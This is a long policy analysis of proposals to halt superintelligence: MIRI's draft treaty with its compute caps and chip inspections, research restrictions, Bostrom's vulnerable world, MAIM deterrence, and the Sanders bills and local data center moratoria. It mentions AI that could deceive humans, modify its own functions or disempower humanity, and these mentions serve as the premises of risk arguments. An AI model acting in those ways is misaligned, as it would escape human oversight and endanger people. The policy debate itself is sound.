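Developers had already passed the main limit of 10^24 FLOP many times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times that much computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Barnett and his colleagues cite the precedent of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They set the limit low because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of computation. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

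Developers could use only techniques on an approved list for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the technical body could halt a run that produced worrying results. It could also authorize larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses for counting. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of that speed. Sixteen of them then perform

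16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP a second

At this rate they need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. The table repeats the calculation for other hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the first row assumes a computer with a fifth of an H100's speed.

| Hardware | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
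|---|---|---|---|
| One home computer | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 760 H100s, the American export threshold of November 2026 | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Barnett and his colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilization, which gives 7.3 days and two years for the sixteen chips. Under either set of assumptions, hardly anyone could accidentally break the rules at home. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI describes them as roughly the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Universities and small companies are therefore the least powerful groups that would regularly have to deal with inspectors. The threshold is still nearly 50 times lower than the American export rule's, so it would apply to many more organizations.

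The figures also show a weakness in the draft. A group with sixteen unregistered chips, which nobody would have to inspect or approve beforehand, could illegally give an existing model 10^23 FLOP of further training in six months, or in about ten weeks on the draft's assumptions. The model would have to be small enough to fit on the chips.

The limit on memory would also make it illegal for people to run the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on their own machines. The model needs about 1,500 gigabytes even in a compressed form, and sixteen H100s hold 1,280. People could download it and use it through a registered data center, and they could still run smaller models privately.

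### Finding the chips and watching them

To verify that the others were complying, countries would first have to find the hardware. Owners would have to declare their clusters, and officials would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can spot the largest sites, and electricity data can expose a data center disguised as, say, an aluminum smelter. Inspectors at chip factories would track new chips until they were installed in a registered facility.

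Large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. An appendix to the draft gives governments one day to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. The treaty text requires them to find and consolidate everything within 120 days. The appendix's schedule is more believable, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are easy to miss.

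Inspectors must also know what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables between the chips, which would let a company serve its customers but make large training runs impractical. They could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Devices built into the chips might eventually allow remote inspection, but the draft cites an estimate that developing ones a capable government could not easily defeat would take two to five years.

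Governments already accept similar supervision of nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Large data centers, like reactors, are expensive, easy to spot and fairly few, so their owners could probably tolerate comparable supervision.

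Chips are harder to safeguard than uranium in one respect. Enriching uranium to weapons grade takes time, but a data center can switch from permitted to forbidden work almost at once. A data center with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in seven hours, so monthly inspections would be of little use. The low limit provides a margin, since a run a thousand times larger would take the same data center about ten months.

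Nuclear inspection has also failed in a few countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and did the same. That record is respectable because several countries can have nuclear weapons without ending the world. MIRI's researchers believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so by their standard a treaty on AI could not allow even one such exception.

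To catch hidden projects, the draft provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors get into a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most twenty a year. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would alarm the other country, but it would not show whether the site held a hidden project. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft relies instead on both countries' spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, whom members must offer asylum.

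### Why the draft restricts research

If better methods cut the computation needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, the sixteen-chip threshold would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection, and within four years it would be low enough to cover home computers. Barnett and his colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose slowing research into such methods.

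The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Members would have to stop anyone in their territory from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

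Each government would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. An American scientist might have to answer a Chinese official's questions, although an American official could sit in.

How many people this would affect depends on how broadly officials read the rules. The draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI. Watching only the few hundred would resemble the security rules for nuclear scientists, but a good idea can come from outside that group, and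 watching everyone who could make a useful contribution would be a much larger undertaking.

The closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. Nobody knows whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The draft also cites the American arms-export rules that once covered encryption. That example doesn't help its case, because Daniel Bernstein sued over the rules and the government eventually backed down.

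### Outsiders, violators and the way out

Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. They would also need the technical body's permission to buy other advanced chips, including the kind used in phones. They could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries unless members decided to stop that too. These terms would give even a reluctant government a strong reason to join.

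A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then call for sanctions or require the member to give up hardware. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, against a country or group trying to build superintelligence. The member taking action would have to explain its aims publicly, keep the action proportionate and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would agree not to retaliate. In posts on LessWrong, Abecassis, who helped write the draft, likens the arrangement to a defensive military coalition between former rivals.

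States already use force in this way, as the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 showed. Written conditions might restrain them. But the draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A country could therefore expose itself to attack by training a model like the one DeepSeek trained in 2024, if another member judged force necessary and proportionate. The council reviews such attacks afterward, but it acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

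As written, the draft is closer to a ban than to a pause. It has no end date. Barnett and his colleagues suggest lifting the halt when alignment research has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods work, which they think could take decades, but none of the fifteen articles contains these conditions. In practice the halt would end when Washington and Beijing both agreed to end it, or when one of them broke away. A country that wanted to leave legally would have to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its registered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

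Even a halt that governments meant to be temporary might become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong, raises the concern that AI advances quickly only because investors expect it to, and that a pause would scare them off, leaving little to drive progress except slow improvements in chips. The writer considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The economic point is plausible for a few years, but investors returned to AI after earlier slumps, and MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep selling their existing models. The political obstacles to restarting look more serious, because two rival governments would have to agree that it was safe.

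### The vulnerable world

The fear of a surveillance state comes from how these rules would grow. A lasting halt would begin by policing chips. As AI methods improve, governments would also have to police research, and researchers do much of their work by talking and writing. The officials who decide which ideas are forbidden would answer to a council that no electorate can remove, and half of that council would represent a one-party state. Nora Belrose's warning of worldwide tyranny rests on this kind of expansion.

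In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how far such control might have to go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it. He defines devastation as killing at least 15% of humanity or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

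Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 potential attackers among 8.2 billion people. Banning the materials would be hopeless and punishing attackers afterward would be too late, so governments would have to detect and stop every attack in advance.

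Bostrom then imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do this. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring everyone on earth would cost less than 1% of world output if the system cost $140 a person each year. For today's population, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which the scheme would become affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost to build.

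Bostrom does not recommend the panopticon. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority impose its opinions on everyone, and that a bad world government might never fall. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he does not say whether that reason outweighs the dangers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks the surveillance scheme. In the comments, the essay's writer accepted that some of its wording made Bostrom sound more committed to the idea than he is.

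The economist Robin Hanson made a better objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replied that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of more governance should look just as hard for unfamiliar harms. A reader who learns the panopticon's exact price but only a few of its dangers gets a lopsided picture.

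Frontier AI is not yet like the glass-and-battery bomb, because nobody can train a leading model with household materials. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could give states a dangerous incentive to strike first. He thinks that kind of danger calls for agreements between governments, and he doubts that watching citizens would help. He also gives an example of a narrower control, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order instead of every laboratory being allowed to buy a DNA-making machine. MIRI's draft treaty would control chips in much the same way.

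If methods improved until a home computer could train a dangerous model, governments would face the problem Bostrom designed his panopticon to solve. Barnett and his colleagues want to restrict research now partly because they fear that outcome, so they and their critics are both trying to avoid a surveillance state.

### Would no treaty mean more freedom?

Barnett and his colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that gathers AI hardware in one place and tracks researchers. They answer that building superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. If someone managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight.

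This argument is serious for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but less persuasive to people who expect AI to develop slowly and spread among many competing companies. It also assumes that the governments enforcing the halt would not secretly build superintelligence themselves, although they would have the chips, the remaining experts and the authority to keep everyone else out.

The draft's safeguards require members to protect whistleblowers, allow inspectors to pass on only relevant information, and let the two leading powers veto each other's proposals. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing would make it harder for either to use the treaty body against the other, but it would not protect citizens of either country from their own government. Barnett and his colleagues also point out that the United States already spies extensively, including on its own people. This makes their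 proposal less of a break with current practice, but it will not reassure people who already object to that spying.

Another reply is that waiting would bring harsher measures. In Bostrom's example, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He adds that a sudden danger might leave a government only days or hours, too little time to build a reliable surveillance system. MIRI's researchers apply similar reasoning to AI. As long as no dangerous model exists, inspectors only have to prevent large training runs. Once one exists, they must also control its use and, if its weights have leaked, look for copies.

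An argument from a possible future emergency can justify almost any power in advance. Bostrom considers building a surveillance system and leaving it mostly unused until a crisis, but he concedes that its existence would make oppression more likely. The argument is strongest for measures that are mild now and would be much harder to introduce later. Registering large clusters of chips fits this description, because each year there are more chips in more places.

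### Chips and ideas

The hardware rules are intrusive but tolerable. They would require more inspectors than the American chip controls do, but not a police state. They apply to equipment worth half a million dollars or more, and inspectors can check most of it without knowing anyone's opinions or reading private messages. Some methods for finding smaller clusters are less pleasant, including sting operations and asking citizens to report hidden chips as a patriotic duty. Democracies use such methods against arms dealers, and courts can supervise them.

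The restrictions on research are much harder to defend. Forbidding people to teach or publish an idea is censorship, even when the reason is good. The draft bans methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". No researcher could be sure in advance which methods that covers, and officials could change its scope without new legislation. Barnett and his colleagues expect that penalties may need to be severe, and in a footnote they suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A cautious scientist would avoid anything close to what is banned and might abandon useful work that is permitted.

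Research is also where enforcement is least reliable. Barnett and his colleagues concede that a few people with common hardware might develop a new approach to AI without anyone noticing. They suggest that governments start with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. The Index of Forbidden Books worked similarly, and it did lasting harm to Italian scholarship.

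A longer halt needs much more policing. For a year or two, governments could set the training limit low enough to leave a margin for better training methods, and let research continue. Peter Barnett would give this approach only a few months. Over several decades, better methods would almost certainly make a fixed limit on hardware ineffective. The fear of a surveillance state is therefore a much stronger objection to MIRI's draft than to the six-month pause in the 2023 letter.

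AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and five others, takes the opposite approach to research. Countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Openness would let rivals see what the others were doing without secret files on scientists, and it would spread power more widely. But published research would also help anyone who broke the agreement, so this plan depends even more on controlling chips. To deter cheating, it relies on a standoff in which countries can destroy each other's computing power.

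### Sabotage without a treaty

Governments might restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that each country would hold back because it would expect its rivals to disrupt any project that came close to building superintelligence, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers.

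The standoff would not require interviews with scientists or a register of university computers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI suggest that the world may drift into it by default. They add that it can be stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is building. Governments would therefore still need good intelligence about data centers, but with no treaty forbidding concealment, they would have to get it by spying.

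Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies learned to protect their systems against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain. A government might not believe that threat until the missiles were in the air. Companies also need strong security to prevent the theft of their models' weights, so the same security that slows the spread of AI could weaken this form of deterrence.

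*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and greater resilience in place of threats of preventive war. MIRI's draft combines the two approaches by offering inspections and a dispute procedure while keeping airstrikes in reserve. A threat of force is probably less dangerous when both sides agree on what would trigger the use of force and have a hotline to settle misunderstandings.

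### Whether to prepare or to prohibit

Some strategists would rather not choose yet. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarizes a paper from RAND, an American research institute that advises the US government. The paper compares seven strategies, including a verifiable worldwide moratorium above set thresholds and a plan in which the United States stops its own frontier development and, if necessary, destroys foreign programs. It recommends a strategy called "Freedom of Action", because the best choice depends on things nobody knows, such as how close AI is to becoming dangerous and whether countries can cooperate to restrain it. RAND wants the United States to spend money now on tools that would keep several choices open, including ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements.

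Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly lists "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it, as a separate requirement alongside progress in safety research and good estimates of risk. A government can build that ability without deciding when to use it. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), concentrates on avoiding strategic disaster whatever pace AI takes, and proposes neither winning the race nor slowing it.

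RAND's advice overlaps with the first steps toward MIRI's treaty. MIRI imagines governments working up to the full text in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack vital infrastructure, then track their own chips, warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together. Supporters and opponents of a halt could both accept most of these steps, and inspectors would learn whether slow cables and repeated computations expose a forbidden training run. Nobody has yet tried these methods between rival governments on the scale a treaty would need.

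The time to prepare is also limited, and nobody knows when it will run out. Barnett and his colleagues expect verification to become harder as chips spread, governments build secret data centers and models learn to do AI research themselves. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, concludes in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), an essay in Time, that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He had earlier helped draft *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban the development of AI above a worldwide limit on computing power.

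A national law against superintelligence would be quicker to pass than a treaty, and it would show other countries that the government was serious. But without inspections it would bind only those who chose to obey it, and the legislature would still have to specify which training runs it forbids. Enforcing the law would require the same registers, inspectors and technical tests that RAND wants the government to start paying for now.

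## Bills in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and stop data centers

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont sponsored two bills that would restrict AI in the United States without a treaty. One would outlaw superintelligence and pause the training of the largest models, and the other would halt the construction of AI data centers. Neither has come to a vote. The data center bill has better prospects, largely because people who aren't worried about human extinction can support it too.

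### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’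 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

The pause has a clear threshold, ten times higher than the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training run at about twice that threshold. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improved.

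The condition for ending the pause gives the president a lot of influence over how long it lasts. A president who disliked the pause could fill the department quickly and have it write weak rules, while one who wanted to prolong it could leave posts empty.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their plan, Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violate or try to circumvent the rules. They compare these terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution.

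### Would existing models be illegal?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill.

| Source of the definition | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Common usage | AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone can easily modify to do so |
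| The bill, as Stan describes it | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks |

The summary's definition probably covers models that people already use. Leading chatbots can write, translate, program and answer exam questions at least as well as most people, and those tasks would ordinarily count as a broad range. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). That term usually means AI that equals human ability, which is enough to meet the summary's definition.

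The bill's definition is narrower, but whether a model meets it still depends on which humans the department uses for comparison. Suppose the department tests a model on 100 tasks, and the model beats an average adult on 70 of them and a leading specialist on 15. The model would be an illegal superintelligence if compared with the average adult, but nowhere near one if compared with the specialist. The department could also change the result by its choice of tasks. Programming and mathematics tasks would favor today's models much more than visual puzzles would.

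Both versions also cover any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to the summary, this includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", which is a far lower threshold. A model good at hacking or propaganda could arguably undermine a government without threatening humanity.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would be much milder than a ban. A literal ban on the ability to deceive would cover nearly all language models, because any capable one can write a convincing lie on request.

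The sponsors almost certainly don't intend this. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about using AI in medicine. But future officials would apply the text, and they could interpret it more broadly. The Commerce Department's November export rule already uses "super intelligence" for ordinary AI chips and servers.

This discretion could become repressive in two ways. Officials could declare one company's model illegal and spare a similar one from a company they liked. They could also pursue individuals. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. Only a few companies would have to delete a closed model, but copies of an open-weight model would be on private computers, and a person who ran one might be "deploying" it and risk prison.

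American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. Striking down a vague ban on superintelligence would protect citizens, but it might leave the country without a ban. Congress could protect citizens and keep the ban by having the department publish its tests in advance and by exempting people who merely use a model. It could also set deadlines for the department's decisions and give companies a right of appeal, both of which the judges in *Bernstein* found missing from the rules on encryption.

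Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would begin without them, so Chinese developers could catch up in the meantime.

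### Stopping construction

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers, including those already under construction. It covers any facility used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers facilities that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have equipment typical of AI, either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each.

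Under the moratorium, existing data centers could keep running and training models. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so a 20-megawatt site can power about 14,000 of them. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in Sanders's other bill, in three weeks. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, would need about six hours. The moratorium would therefore slow AI development over several years but do little to stop the next model.

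Unlike a pause on training alone, a halt to data center construction would limit the overhang of computing power available for training when the pause ended, because companies would have nowhere in the United States to install more chips.

To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure all of the following, and one of those laws would have to end it explicitly:

- The federal government reviews AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
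- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them from their jobs.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each data center.

The conditions for lifting the moratorium amount to most of a progressive economic program, and Congress could debate for decades whether a law prevents job losses. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium whenever it had the votes, so in practice the conditions would bind nobody and mainly show what the sponsors want in exchange for lifting it.

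The export section at the end of the bill would ban sending computer hardware abroad for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, unless the receiving country had comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so the ban would cut off Britain and Japan as well as China. Huawei could still sell its own chips to anyone.

Enforcement would bother very few people. The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and refuse future permits to violators, and it would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water use, noise and wages. The construction section contains no prison terms. Data centers are large buildings with heavy power connections, so officials could enforce the moratorium without knowing what people do on their own computers.

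### Support from both parties

Sanders introduced the bill alone on March 25, 2026. Its findings quote both the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) counted nine Democratic cosponsors. Representative Terri Sewell of Alabama joined as a cosponsor in July. Her office's *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026) gives the demand for water and other public resources in districts like hers as a reason.

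Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3. The following week, Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his fellow Republicans to act on AI before they lost their Senate majority and called for a moratorium on data centers, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). In February, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to supply their own power.

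Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, hosted a press conference at the Capitol on November 17, where a group of House Democrats demanded passage of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Chellie Pingree of Maine, who blamed data centers for higher costs, a strained power grid and dirtier air and water. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor, also spoke.

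The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a national moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response" to a real problem. He would instead make developers pay the extra cost of power. He also warned against confusing politicians who want accountability with those prepared to stop construction nationwide. Blumenthal, for example, has not called for a moratorium.

### How a town can stop a data center

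Cities and counties have already stopped some data center construction. In August 2025 a developer wanted to build a data center campus for an undisclosed user on 440 acres in St. Charles, Missouri, near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. Residents packed public meetings, the developer withdrew, and the city council then voted unanimously to accept no data center applications for a year. The council could do this under its ordinary power over land use, without taking a position on superintelligence.

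By January 2026 at least ten cities and counties in Georgia had passed temporary bans on data centers, the Guardian reported. That August Senator Raphael Warnock visited the proposed site of an OpenAI data center there and called for a statewide moratorium. He would exempt projects that don't raise water or power bills, don't pollute or make too much noise, and don't involve secrecy agreements or special deals for developers.

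In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, which would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, where many residents wanted the jobs.

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion worth of data center projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of the blocked projects may have moved elsewhere.

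People who fear extinction from superintelligence have achieved nothing comparable in American law. They have to convince others of a danger nobody has seen, then get Congress to create new powers and perhaps China to agree. Someone who objects to a noisy data center nearby can complain to a local council that already has the power to refuse a permit. The council can act within weeks, and its members may lose their seats if they fail to act. Neighbors will also notice if the developer ignores a ban and starts building.

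Higher electricity bills spread opposition to data centers beyond their neighbors. A utility may build power plants and lines for a data center and recover part of the cost from all its customers. Customers who live far away then have a reason to oppose the data center, whatever they think of AI.

These complaints can slow AI only until developers address them. A company that pays for its own power plant and builds on remote land with quiet cooling would satisfy Warnock and the GRID Act, and could then train any model it wanted. The delay might last a few years and would have little to do with whether AI had become safe.

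### What polls can and can't show

Most Americans say they favor caution about AI. The Future of Life Institute polled them shortly before it released its statement on superintelligence. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, surveyed them about safety rules. Gallup asked about data centers in 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
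|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September 29 to October 5, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when developers should create superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Gallup, April 25 to May 5, 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules, 9% speed |
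| Gallup, March 2026 | About 1,000 US adults | Favor or oppose an AI data center in your area | About 70% opposed |

The institute's 64% combines people who want to wait with people who never want superhuman AI. The wording also favors the institute's position, since few people would tell a pollster that they want a machine nobody can control. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, but that description isn't neutral either. Gallup's question on rules is fairer because it mentions a downside, slower progress. But that downside is vague, and people might respond differently if it were described as a later cure for cancer.

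None of these questions is about the bills in Congress. After the midterms, Sanders said that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium. He may be right, but people can oppose a data center nearby without opposing all of them, just as many people who want more housing oppose an apartment block next door.

Support for a ban on superintelligence is also a poor guide to how people vote, because someone can favor a ban and choose a candidate entirely for other reasons. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published on October 1, 2026, only 17% of adults approved of how Trump was handling the cost of living, which suggests that it was one of those reasons. Data centers became a major issue in the midterms, and power bills are part of the cost of living.

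The results don't show that opposing data centers wins elections. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas told an audience in July that "people in Kansas are on fire" about data centers and that he would support local moratoria. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio proposed making technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment they need. Both Republicans lost, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). Voters evidently cared more about other issues, or thought Democrats would do at least as much about data centers.

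### Money, state laws and a single senator

When voters pay little attention to an issue, donors have more influence over it. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, though the regulation it promotes also falls well short of a ban.

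The industry has also asked the federal government to override state laws on AI, arguing that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a tax and spending bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also called for a national law to override them, but said it should largely leave alone state rules on data center infrastructure. The federal government may therefore be less likely to override local data center moratoria than to override state laws on AI models.

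In September 2026, Senate negotiators offered a draft bill that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Supporters of a pause might accept this trade if they trusted the government to use its power to block models. If the government never used it, they would have given up the state laws for nothing. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

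Bills milder than Sanders's also failed. On September 29 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make safety reviews mandatory. He used unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two weeks earlier a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had failed in the same way (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Because a single objection let the Senate avoid voting on each bill, neither defeat shows how a majority would have voted.

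### The votes needed in 2027

All these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The table uses the seat counts in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) and assumes that every member votes.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats, including allied independents | About 255 | At least 54 |
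| Votes to pass a bill that the president signs | 218 | 60, to end debate |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed for an override, if all Democrats agree | About 35 | Up to 13 |

Democratic leaders will control which bills come to a vote, and McGovern is likely to have a large say in the House. But an ordinary bill would need votes from up to six Republican senators, and Hawley is the only one who has called for a national moratorium. The Democrats could change the Senate's rules to pass it with a simple majority, but that would not let them override a veto. Trump, who describes AI as a race that the United States must win, would almost certainly veto either of Sanders's bills.

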